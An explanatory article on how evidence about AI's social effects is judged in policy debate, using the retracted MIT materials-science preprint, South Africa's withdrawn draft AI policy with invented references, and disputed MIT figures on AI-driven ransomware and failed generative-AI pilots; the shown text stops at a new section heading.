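# Evidence standards for claims about AI's effects on society in policy debate

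## From a study to a policy document: the terms needed to judge a claim

Evidence standards are the written or habitual rules people use to decide how much weight a factual claim deserves. They matter in debates over artificial intelligence (AI) because lawmakers seldom measure the technology's effects themselves and rely on other people's claims about what AI does to jobs, learning, crime, water supplies and public safety. These claims reach them through academic papers, press coverage, think tanks and official reports. Some have turned out to be wrong. People have invented sources, left key terms undefined, made arithmetic errors, or drawn conclusions that went far beyond what a sound result supported. Some mistakes exaggerate AI's benefits, some exaggerate its harms, and some underrate what it can do. Even people who agree on the facts disagree about how much evidence a government should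 have before it makes a rule.

### The usual route

A claim about AI's effects usually starts in a study. The researchers' university or company issues a press release, journalists report it, a think tank (an organization that researches and recommends policy) cites the result in a paper, and officials then repeat it. Suppose an economist tests an AI writing assistant on 80 people who answer complaints at an insurance company. The example is invented, but the changes in wording that follow are common.

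| Document | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Over two weeks, complaint handlers at one insurer who had the AI assistant wrote 20% more routine letters a day than colleagues without it. | |
| Press release | An AI assistant helps an insurer's complaint handlers write 20% more letters. | "Routine": there was no gain on difficult cases |
| News report | AI makes office workers 20% more productive. | The insurer and the job |
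| Think-tank paper | AI will make the nation's office workers 20% more productive. | The present tense: a statement about what AI does has become a prediction |
| Government strategy | AI will let departments do the same work with a fifth fewer staff. | The difference between output and jobs |

Each writer in this chain tidies up a sentence from the previous document, and none of them lies. The last one also gets the arithmetic wrong, because if everyone does 20% more, the same work needs a sixth fewer people, not a fifth. In health reporting, much of the exaggeration seems to enter early. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) found that exaggerated news tended to go with exaggerated university press releases.

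A reader of the government strategy would have to go back four documents to find the word "routine", and real policy documents often don't cite the sources a reader would need to trace a claim. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined 17.5 million documents in Overton, a searchable index of policy publications. They found references to scholarly work in 7.7% of the documents and to other policy documents in 10.6%. Think tanks cited research in 31.0% of their documents and governments in 4.7%. Some of that gap is probably harmless, since governments publish a great deal that needs no references and Overton's software can miss citations. Still, the gap is consistent with research often reaching officials second-hand.

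Outsiders also send evidence directly to regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal dockets concerning AI. A docket is the public file in which an agency gathers responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. Commenters cited websites more than any other kind of source. In comments of equal length, universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The study did not examine how regulators used these citations.

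### Five kinds of claim

By the end of the invented chain, the claim has become broader and has also changed from a measurement to a prediction, which needs different support. People arguing about AI regularly confuse five kinds of claim: measured effects, correlations, survey answers, exposure estimates and forecasts.

A measured effect is an estimate of a causal effect, the difference between what happened with AI and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually estimate it from a control group of comparable people or tasks without the AI. Suppose the complaint handlers wrote 9 routine letters a day before the trial and 12 once they had the assistant. Over the same two weeks, the control group went from 9 to 10, perhaps because the complaints were easier. The assistant's effect is the difference between 12 and 10, which gives the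 20% figure. Comparing 12 with the 9 from before the trial would overstate the effect as a gain of a third.

If the insurer had given the assistant to volunteers, the fastest staff might have ended up with it, and their speed would explain part of the gap. A randomized trial avoids this by using chance to decide which people or tasks get AI, so the groups differ only by luck. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells departments that AI suits this method because an employer can switch software on for some people and not for others. It also tells evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly. A 20% gain over colleagues who type every letter from scratch is a different finding from the same gain over colleagues who already have good templates.

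The effect size is how big the difference is, here two letters a day, or 20%. With 40 people in each group, a few unusually fast people could change it a lot. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, usually stated at 95%. For the insurer it might run from 4% to 36%, and a larger trial would narrow it. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's manual on evaluation, warns that small studies can miss a real effect or find one that doesn't exist.

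A Swedish trial shows why the confidence interval matters. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading without it. One outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a clear screen. The trial's abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, a drop of 12%, or roughly eleven women in the whole trial. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The result supports the claim that AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", meaning not worse than the standard by more than a set margin, but it doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

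Yet ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening, and The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* states the reduction in its title. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly labels the reduction nonsignificant. The trial had stronger evidence that AI improved sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

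Internal validity is the degree to which a study correctly estimated the effect for the people it studied. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, tasks, places, dates and AI models. Improving one can reduce the other. HM Treasury notes that the rigid way in which a trial has to deliver its intervention can reduce external validity. The insurer's staff had one tool for two weeks while an economist watched, so the trial can't show whether the same office would do much better or no better with next year's model.

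A correlation is a pattern in which two quantities vary together, and it is a weaker claim than causation. Suppose 100 firms that use AI grew by an average of 6% last year, and 100 firms that don't grew by 3%. Firm size could explain the whole difference. If 80 of the AI users are large firms and 80 of the non-users are small, and every large firm grew by 7% and every small one by 2%, the averages come out at 6% and 3% with no effect from AI. Good records of AI use and growth are enough to support the correlation. To support a causal claim, researchers have to compare firms that are alike in other respects, for instance by matching each user with a similar non-user. Even then, HM Treasury cautions, bias arises if an unrecorded factor affects both who takes part and how well they do.

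Survey answers are evidence of what people report. If 60% of managers say that AI saves their staff time, that supports a claim about managers' impressions, and only if the managers who answered resemble those who didn't. A pollster who invites 500 managers and hears back from 50, of whom 30 say yes, can report "60%" even though only 6% of those invited said yes. Readers therefore need to know the exact question, how the pollster chose the sample and how many people replied. Surveys are still the right method for some questions. HM Treasury points out that benefit records show precisely who receives benefits, but measuring unemployment, on its most widely accepted definition, requires a survey.

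An exposure estimate is a judgment of which work tasks AI could do. If a job has ten tasks and the raters think AI could handle four, the job is 40% exposed. This is not a measurement or forecast of jobs lost, though headlines often present it as one. An exposure estimate needs a clear rule for rating tasks, raters who agree when they work separately, and some check against how AI systems perform when people try them on those tasks. Estimating the effect on employment also requires knowing whether employers buy the tools, what the tools cost, and whether customers want more of the work when it becomes cheaper.

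No direct evidence exists for a forecast when someone makes it, but the forecaster may have a track record. A forecaster who gives ten events a 70% chance each should see about seven of them happen. Checking this requires each forecast to have a date, a measurable outcome and, preferably, a range. HM Treasury asks evaluators to compare a policy's costs and benefits with what its planners expected, because the comparison reveals systematic errors and lets analysts adjust the next forecast. The government strategy in the invented example fails at an earlier point, because it contains a staffing forecast that nobody in the chain set out to make.

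### Publication, peer review and combined results

Whatever their design, studies also differ in how thoroughly other specialists have checked them. A working paper is a study released before peer review; one posted to an archive such as arXiv is called a preprint. In peer review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to other researchers in the field, who can ask for changes or advise rejection. They usually judge only the manuscript and seldom rerun the analysis.

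*The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) cites a range of six months to two years for peer review, long enough for an AI company to replace the model that the researchers studied. Writers on AI policy have turned to preprints. Suh and colleagues found that the share of US academic papers on AI and policy citing at least one arXiv preprint rose from under 3% in 2015 to 50% in 2023, then fell to 38% in 2024. In the comments to US regulators, preprints made up 41.9% of citations to research articles. Tran and colleagues found that 401 of the 921 different preprints cited had since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Many of the rest were recent and may still be published in one. A regulator who rejected every preprint would lose much of the newest evidence, so it makes more sense to treat preprint status as a reason to read the methods closely than as a reason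 to reject the paper.

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies into one average effect. Suppose there are three trials of an AI tutor. Two have 100 students each and find gains of 10% and 20%, and the third has 200 students and finds no gain. Weighted by number of students, the average gain is 7.5%. Real meta-analyses use more elaborate weights, but the idea is the same. Combining trials can reveal an effect that each was too small to measure precisely, but it doesn't fix badly run trials. HM Treasury stresses that the result depends on which studies the analysts include and how good those studies are. If one trial measured exam marks and another measured how much students enjoyed the lesson, the 7.5% average would have no clear meaning.

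Evidence hierarchies rank study designs or bodies of evidence by how much confidence they deserve, and meta-analyses tend to sit near the top. Preregistration is a public, dated record of a study's question, main outcome and analysis, made before the researchers see the data. It guards against choosing the main outcome after learning which one looks best.

### Three questions to put to a claim

Few legislators have time to check all of this. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), reduces the checking to three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the test match the claim?

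Their worked example is GPQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems for AI models) with 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. Some developers have taken a high score as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning. So the claim is about reasoning, and the test was of multiple-choice answers in three sciences. Whether they match depends on how much the developer wants to say:

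- That a model can answer specialized multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The score mostly supports this.
- That it can answer graduate-level questions across the specialized sciences. This needs more evidence, for example from medicine and engineering, and from questions without a list of options to choose from.
- That it has a general ability to reason. The score largely fails to support this, since the benchmark doesn't cover many types of reasoning or anything outside science.

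The broadest claim is weak mainly on construct validity, which is whether a test measures the abstract quality that people read into it. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own scoring of the benchmark subjective, and another reader might judge the middle claim more generously. A claim that GPQA can't support may still be true. A model might reason superbly, for example, but the evidence for that has to come from other tests.

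The brief concentrates on what AI models can do, but its questions are also meant to apply to claims about risks and social effects. Applying them to the insurer's 20% figure would show that the press release makes a claim about all letters, although the test covered only routine ones. The questions assume that somebody ran the test and reported it honestly, so a fabricated study could pass if it matched the claim.

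## Evidence that did not exist: a materials-science paper and South Africa's draft AI policy

A paper that leading economists admired in late 2024 would probably have passed all three questions. Its author claimed that a large randomized trial had shown that an AI tool made industrial scientists more inventive. In May 2025 his university announced that it had no confidence in the data. Eleven months later, South Africa's government published a draft AI policy whose reference list included academic articles that did not exist.

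### A trial at an unnamed company

Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) as a preprint in November 2024. In it, he described an experiment in the research laboratory of a large US firm that he didn't name. The firm's AI tool suggested "recipes" for materials with the properties a scientist asked for, and the scientists decided which were worth making and testing. According to the paper, the firm randomly divided 221 teams, with 1,018 scientists in all, into three groups. The first group got the tool in May 2022, and the others followed at intervals of about six months. Scientists still waiting for it served as the control group.

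Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product innovations, measured as prototypes using the new materials, rose by 17%. In the paper's results, output rose by 81% among scientists who were already in the top tenth and hardly at all among the bottom third. He attributed this gap to judgment. By his account, the tool took over 57% of the work of thinking up materials, which left scientists to pick out the promising suggestions, and the best scientists were much better at this. He also reported that 82% of the scientists had become less satisfied with their work.

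Whether AI speeds up science matters a great deal for economic forecasts, because discoveries build on one another. Toner-Rodgers presented his results as the first causal evidence on this question from real-world research and development. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had just won a Nobel prize, called the work "fantastic", and his colleague David Autor said he was "floored". Toner-Rodgers had thanked both of them for their guidance, but the results went against Acemoglu's own view, cited in the paper, that major effects of AI on science were more than a decade away.

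The Wall Street Journal printed the two economists' praise, and The Atlantic and Nature also covered the findings, according to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector by a writer with a background in materials science. The Economist, the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service also cited the paper, according to *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, Stanford's online list of cases.

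### The briefing for Congress

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the nonpartisan staff that supplies members of Congress with research. Its short briefing *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (March 27, 2025) summarized three studies in which employers gave an AI tool to some workers before others. One covered software developers, another customer-support agents, and the third was the Toner-Rodgers paper.

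CRS stated the main result as fact, writing that scientists with early access "discovered 44% more new materials than their peers" who were still waiting. It named the author and linked to a copy on his website, but didn't mention that the paper was an unreviewed preprint. The summary also differed from the December 2024 version of the paper in two ways. CRS wrote that the firm had fired and replaced 3% of its scientists, whereas Toner-Rodgers reported that the workforce had grown because hiring exceeded the losses. CRS also linked lower job satisfaction to the less productive scientists, whereas Toner-Rodgers had found it among scientists who benefited as well. These are small errors like those in the insurance example, and they would have been worth correcting if the study had been sound.

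In the other two studies the briefing cited, less experienced workers gained most from AI. Only the materials paper reported the opposite, and CRS used the contrast to show how much was still unknown about which workers AI would affect most.

In a correction dated May 16, the day MIT publicly disowned the paper, the Congressional Research Service removed the study from its briefing, changed "three" case studies to "two" and added a note explaining why. The revised briefing still concludes that the findings "highlight how much is still unknown". But the two remaining studies agree with each other, so the contrast that originally supported this conclusion is gone. The conclusion may well be right anyway, since two studies can't settle the matter.

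### MIT's statement

When CRS published the briefing, MIT had been reviewing the paper for about seven weeks, but the review was confidential, so CRS could not have known about it. Acemoglu and Autor told The Wall Street Journal that a computer scientist with experience in materials science had approached them in January. He questioned how the technology worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have achieved such gains. The two economists took their concerns to MIT, which opened its review in early February.

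MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) made the result public on May 16. MIT had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research. (Provenance is where the data came from and how the researcher got them.) MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to ask arXiv to withdraw the paper, because it understood that only an author could make that request. He hadn't, so MIT asked arXiv itself. It also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper. No journal had published it, so there was nothing to retract. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

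MIT referred to "misconduct" and reported that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university, but it cited student privacy law and its own policy as reasons for keeping the outcome of the review secret. The BS Detector's author believes that Toner-Rodgers invented the data. MIT's statement leaves open the possibility that a real firm supplied real records that somebody then altered. Either way, legislators can't rely on the 44% figure. The paper's collapse puts the question of whether AI helps scientists back where it stood before November 2024, and isn't evidence that AI fails to help them.

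### The warning signs

Several of the warning signs that The BS Detector lists concern the firm. Few US companies could employ a thousand people just to discover materials, and fewer still would spread them across metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. The blogger used ChatGPT and Gemini to help identify four candidates (3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning), but none fit perfectly. The blogger also found it odd that a company would run such an elaborate trial on its own staff and then give the data to a new doctoral student. The post ends by citing a tweet that said Corning had filed a complaint against Toner-Rodgers in January 2025 for registering a web domain containing the company's name, though the domain's purpose is unclear.

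A materials scientist would also have questioned the paper's measurements. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have measured how novel each material was by comparing its atomic structure with those of known materials. This is difficult even for specialists, and the blogger found the explanation thin. The blogger also objected that a single scale makes little sense for substances as different as alloys and polymers, but this objection is weakened by the fact that Toner-Rodgers restricted the measure to crystals, 64% of the materials in his sample. His measure of quality is harder to defend. It scored each material by how closely it matched target values for properties such as refractive index (how much a material bends light), whereas an industrial laboratory may care more about cost, durability and ease of manufacture.

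The paper's results were also tidy. Almost every outcome moved clearly in one direction, including several that are hard to measure at all. Even a round of layoffs in the final month fell mainly on scientists with poor judgment, as the paper's theory implied.

None of these signs is proof, since honest experiments sometimes give clean results and economists often agree to keep a firm's name secret. Both of the other studies in the CRS briefing included a company that CRS didn't name, so a rule against anonymous firms would have excluded them too. The signs were also much easier to see in hindsight. The blogger had read the press coverage months earlier but hadn't opened the paper, because it seemed unsurprising that AI would make researchers more productive. The chemist Robert Palgrave was skeptical from the beginning, but mostly because "novelty" is hard to define in materials science.

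Peer review might not have caught the problems. Toner-Rodgers's website reported that the journal had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper, which usually means that the editors might publish it. The paper's weakest parts were about materials, and the blogger suspects that an economics journal would have accepted them.

### South Africa's reference list

Toner-Rodgers's paper was already unreliable when others began repeating its claims. In South Africa, the invented evidence entered while officials were preparing the government's draft AI policy.

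The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) ran to 86 pages. It appeared in the Government Gazette on April 10 with the Cabinet's approval, and the public had two months to comment. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department describing the draft as a work in progress, but its plans were substantial. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists a proposed national commission on AI, an ethics board, a regulator and an ombudsperson. An "AI insurance superfund" would have compensated people harmed by AI when liability was unclear. The department also planned tax breaks, grants and subsidies to encourage companies to work with the government, Reuters reported in *South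 Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Organizations using AI would have had to keep people in charge of critical decisions.

Two weeks after publication, the reporters Brederode and Moser broke the story in News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). At least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. A chatbot most likely "hallucinated" them, meaning it produced references that looked right but weren't real. According to AcademicJobs' *The Discovery of Fictitious References in South Africa's Draft AI Policy*, one of the six was an article about regulating AI in the "AI Policy Journal", which does not exist. Techdirt reported that Damien Charlotin, a researcher who has built software to find invented citations, also flagged at least four in the draft before the government withdrew it.

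The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy on April 26. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, quotes him as calling the failure "not a mere technical issue". He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control. Semafor wrote in *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) that the episode raised questions about the state's ability to regulate AI at all.

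By then the draft had gone through civil servants, subject-matter consultations, a ministerial review and the Cabinet, and nobody had verified the references, according to The Next Web. In September Malatsi maintained that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onward, as Schutters reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026). His admission the same month gave Whitehead (2026) its title, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. The two statements are compatible, because a minister can argue hard over what a policy proposes without checking its references. Each extra layer of review also makes it easier to assume that somebody else has checked them.

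The fake articles discredited the draft but did not show that its proposals were bad. DLA Piper's criticisms would apply even if all 67 references had been genuine. The firm asked, for instance, who would pay for the superfund, who would qualify for compensation and how it would be calculated. Withdrawing the draft left these questions unanswered, but it removed a document whose readers could no longer tell which parts were based on research.

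Replacing the draft policy has been slow. The Cabinet approved its withdrawal in June so that the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies could rework the text, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The department's formal notice, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), followed on June 12. By then the department had suspended two officials as a precaution and was still investigating, as ITWeb reported in *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The department was also enforcing an internal policy on its staff's use of AI, and it aimed to submit a new draft to the Cabinet in November and open it for comment in January 2027.

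*South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that by late October the Cabinet date had slipped to March 2027, with public comment only after that. On November 24, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that the officials rewriting the policy had told members of parliament they had no mandate to brief them. Meanwhile, the parliamentary committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. South Africans will probably have waited about a year for a second chance to comment.

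### How common are invented references?

Other countries have had similar cases. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund money to the Australian government over an AI-assisted report that contained fabricated material (Steyn, *AI Hallucinations Have Moved From the Chatbot to the Cabinet Room*). *The AI policy that AI broke* (Ndlovu, 2026) groups South Africa's case with others in US courtrooms and Australian government reports, and Semafor mentions similar problems at European universities.

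These examples show that invented evidence appears in more than one country and profession, but not how common it is in academic papers or government documents. A list of scandals leaves out documents with sound references and inventions that nobody noticed. Estimating a rate would require checking every reference in a random sample of documents. Even for South Africa's draft policy, the six known fake references are a minimum, since they are only the ones journalists caught.

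### Two checks

The materials paper needed confirmation from somebody other than the author that the firm existed, had run the trial and had supplied the records. A signed data agreement between the firm and the university would be a good start. A supervisor, university research office or journal editor could then call the firm, using a number found independently of the author, and ask a manager to confirm the arrangement. The firm's name could stay secret from everybody else.

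Toner-Rodgers offered other assurances. He thanked 21 people by name, listed his funders and gave an approval number from MIT's ethics committee for his survey of the scientists. None of this showed that anyone besides him had dealt with the company.

If the trial never took place, one phone call to the company would probably have revealed that. Detecting altered records would be harder, because an outsider would have to compare some of the paper's figures with the company's own files. Companies might refuse to allow this, and economists could lose some genuine studies as a result. Confirming that a trial happened requires much less from a company, and it seems a reasonable requirement for a result that may influence national policy.

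CRS couldn't have called the company, because it didn't know which company it was. Journals' data-sharing rules couldn't help either, because they don't apply to preprints. But CRS could have asked MIT or the author whether anyone else had confirmed the data. If it got no answer, it could have told Congress that the 44% came from one student's unreviewed paper about a company that nobody had identified. Members of Congress could then have discounted the figure accordingly.

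The CRS briefing's link to the materials-science paper led to a real document with a real author and many tables, so opening it would not have exposed the problem. In South Africa, someone other than the drafter could have exposed the problem by looking up each of the 67 works and checking that the author, title and journal matched. At five minutes each, that takes less than six hours. Doing this across a whole government would add only modest work, because few policy documents cite research.

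Software such as Charlotin's can do a first check. A person still has to open each source it clears and read the relevant passage, because a chatbot can also cite a real article for a claim that isn't in it.

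## Percentages without a clear definition: AI in ransomware and failed company pilots

Of two reports that came out of MIT in 2025, one became known for the claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks, and the other for the claim that 95% of organizations got nothing from generative AI. Both percentages lack a clear definition of what was counted. Looking up references and phoning companies would have done little to stop either report, because the criminal gangs in the first exist and nobody seems to have claimed that the interviews in the second were invented.

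### How the ransomware paper counted attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks (2,272 of 2,811) to gangs that used AI. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

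The paper labeled eight gangs "AI-enabled" and counted every attack on record for each of them: 815 by LockBit, 548 by RansomHub, 314 by Akira and 595 by five smaller gangs. It does not describe checking individual attacks for signs of AI.

The paper gives no rule for which gangs get the label and supports each label with a single footnote. Four of the eight footnotes lead to US government advisories about the gangs. The one for Akira leads to an article whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". Even if that prediction was right, it can't show that Akira used AI in 2024.

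The paper presents the total of 2,811 as all recorded ransomware attacks, but a later table lists ten gangs whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Attacks by anyone else are missing, so the paper's percentage is eight gangs' share of the attacks by ten gangs. The later table also calls the remaining two gangs, Play and Medusa, "AI-associated". They account for the other 19%, so by that table the figure should have been 100%.

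Even a correct total would not have solved the main problem, which is that a gang can use AI without its attacks depending on it. Suppose two gangs carry out 100 attacks between them in a year. The larger gang carries out 80, and in ten of those it uses a chatbot to correct the English in its emails to victims. Two of those ten victims would have deleted the email if the spelling had been worse. The smaller gang carries out the other 20 attacks without AI.

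| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of attacks came from a gang that used AI? | 80% |
| In what share of attacks did the gang use AI? | 10% |
| What share of attacks would have failed without AI? | 2% |

The paper's method answers the first question. A government deciding whether to restrict criminals' access to AI models needs the answer to the third, because restrictions might prevent most attacks if that share is 80% and hardly any if it is 2%. The gang-based figure isn't a safe upper limit, because the smaller gang might have used a chatbot all year without any investigator noticing.

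Most of the exaggeration here occurred in the paper itself, whereas in the invented insurance example the claim grew a little in each document. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but in the subtitle and the summary on the second page, AI drives 80% of attacks. MIT Sloan then published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. By September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) was describing the attacks in the trade press as "powered by artificial intelligence".

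### The critics and the withdrawal

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, called the paper "almost complete nonsense". He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware gang as using AI, and said this was untrue of many gangs he monitored. On how attackers usually get in, Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that incident responders still find stolen passwords and unpatched equipment.

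Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, criticized the definition. As Hutchins read the paper, a gang counted if it was known to use AI for anything at all, and the authors never explained how they knew this. He had tracked many of the gangs in his job and was sure that they did not use AI. Neither man published data with these remarks, and it would be very hard to prove that a secretive gang has never used a chatbot. But the authors had published a figure to two decimal places, so it was up to them to support it.

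Hutchins also complained that some of the gangs had disbanded before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed. This is a fair criticism of the paper's examples, but it doesn't affect the 80.83%, since all ten gangs in the count had attacks on record in 2024. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered because they spread with little human help, which is true of any computer worm.

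A stricter count would have given a much lower number. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, an opinion piece, accepts that one of the eight gangs, FunkSec, probably used generative AI to help develop its ransomware. FunkSec carried out 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6%. This isn't a good estimate of AI's role either, because other gangs may have used AI to write emails or choose victims. The same article cites the UK National Cyber Security Centre's forecast that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective. Criminals may well use AI far more now than they did in 2024, but the paper can't be the baseline for measuring that change.

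MIT Sloan took the paper down in the autumn of 2025 and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It kept the blog post under a more neutral title, according to Techzine. Siegel promised a new version as fast as possible, but none seems to have appeared. He told reporters that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. These points were much more modest than the paper's subtitle, and with the second he came close to admitting that nobody had yet measured what the 80% was supposed to measure.

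TechRadar had earlier reported that 80% of ransomware was powered by AI. Pixel Envy noticed that the same journalist wrote both stories, that the second didn't mention the first, and that the first had no correction. Anyone who finds the older article through a search engine will still see the 80% figure presented as fact.

### The 95% failure rate

The other report did define success, but in several ways. In July 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They produced the report with Project NANDA, an MIT initiative that builds infrastructure for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. They interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300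 publicly announced AI projects.

The paper never shows where the 95% comes from. The closest thing to a source is a chart about AI tools built for a specific task, such as reviewing contracts. It shows that 60% of organizations had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. Subtracting 5 from 100 gives the "95% failure rate" mentioned below the chart.

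Most of the organizations in that 95% never ran a pilot, so they shouldn't be counted as failures. If the chart is right, 80 of every 100 organizations hadn't run one, and five of the other 20 succeeded. The failure rate among organizations that ran a pilot would then be 75%, which is still poor.

The chart also covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 40% of organizations had successfully implemented. The 5% figure excludes these companies on the grounds that chatbots mainly make individuals more productive and don't show up in profits. Yet a note on the task-specific tools defines a tool as a success if users or executives reported a marked and lasting gain in productivity *or* profit. Saving an hour a day could therefore count as a return if the tool was built for contract review, but not if it was ChatGPT.

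An appendix defines success differently again, as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and states that the authors measured returns six months after the pilot. The authors also report that large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, which means many of these companies' projects could have been on schedule and still counted as failures. They acknowledge that six months may be too short and that this could understate success.

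The report also applies the same 5% figure to organizations, pilots and tools, although these are not interchangeable. If ten companies each run ten pilots and one pilot succeeds at each company, the success rate is 10% for pilots but 100% for companies. The interviewers had asked how many pilots each organization had launched since January 2024 and how many were now in use at scale, so the report could have included both totals.

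The report also gives deployment rates of about 67% for tools developed with an outside partner and about 33% for tools built in-house. If even the less successful method worked a third of the time, an overall success rate of 5% is impossible under the same definition. A table on the same page gives almost identical numbers as shares of all deployments rather than as success rates.

The sample would have been too small for a precise figure even with a good definition. The authors say that the chart's numbers came from interviews, and 5% of 52 organizations is two or three. If three of 52 randomly sampled organizations had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 16%. But the sample wasn't random, because it included only organizations willing to talk about their AI projects. The authors acknowledge that these may differ from the rest, but don't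 know in which direction. A larger sample recruited the same way would have narrowed the interval without removing this bias.

The press added its own definitions. On August 18, Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of pilot programs achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a much stricter standard than any positive return. It also described the research as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, which doesn't match the report. The next day, Fortune wrote in another article that 95% of organizations had reported no effect on profit and loss. Few readers could compare these versions with the original because it was behind an online form, as Raynovich (2025) complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*. Investors treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole and sold shares. Three days after its first story, Fortune pointed out that this wasn't quite what the research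 had found.

### How far other surveys support the report

The report on failed company pilots is more cautious than its headline. It labels its findings preliminary, calls the chart's figures "directionally accurate", and warns that the gap between bought and home-built tools might reflect the kind of company that chooses each. Those who repeated the findings left out much of this caution. The Swiss School of Management's *Crossing the GenAI Divide*, for example, calls the report "a rigorous study".

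Other evidence also supports their broad picture, in which many companies use AI but few earn much from it yet. In the consulting firm McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), 88% of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, up from 78% a year earlier. Most of these organizations were still experimenting or running pilots.

The share of companies that succeed with AI depends on how success is defined. McKinsey's 2026 survey classified a company as a high performer if it credited AI with at least 5% of its operating profit. Only 6% of respondents' companies qualified, the same as in 2025, according to Kanerika's *State of AI Report 2026*. It would be wrong to report this as "94% of companies fail with AI", because a company that credited AI with 4% of its operating profit would be in that 94% despite getting a return.

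So although McKinsey's 6% is close to the NANDA report's 5%, it doesn't confirm that the other organizations got nothing. McKinsey's figures are managers' own estimates, and a manager who approved the spending has a reason to overstate the benefits. But McKinsey states what a company must report to count as a high performer and repeats the survey each year, so readers can at least tell whether the results have changed. A firmer answer would require a random sample of companies and some check against their accounts.

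### Commercial interests

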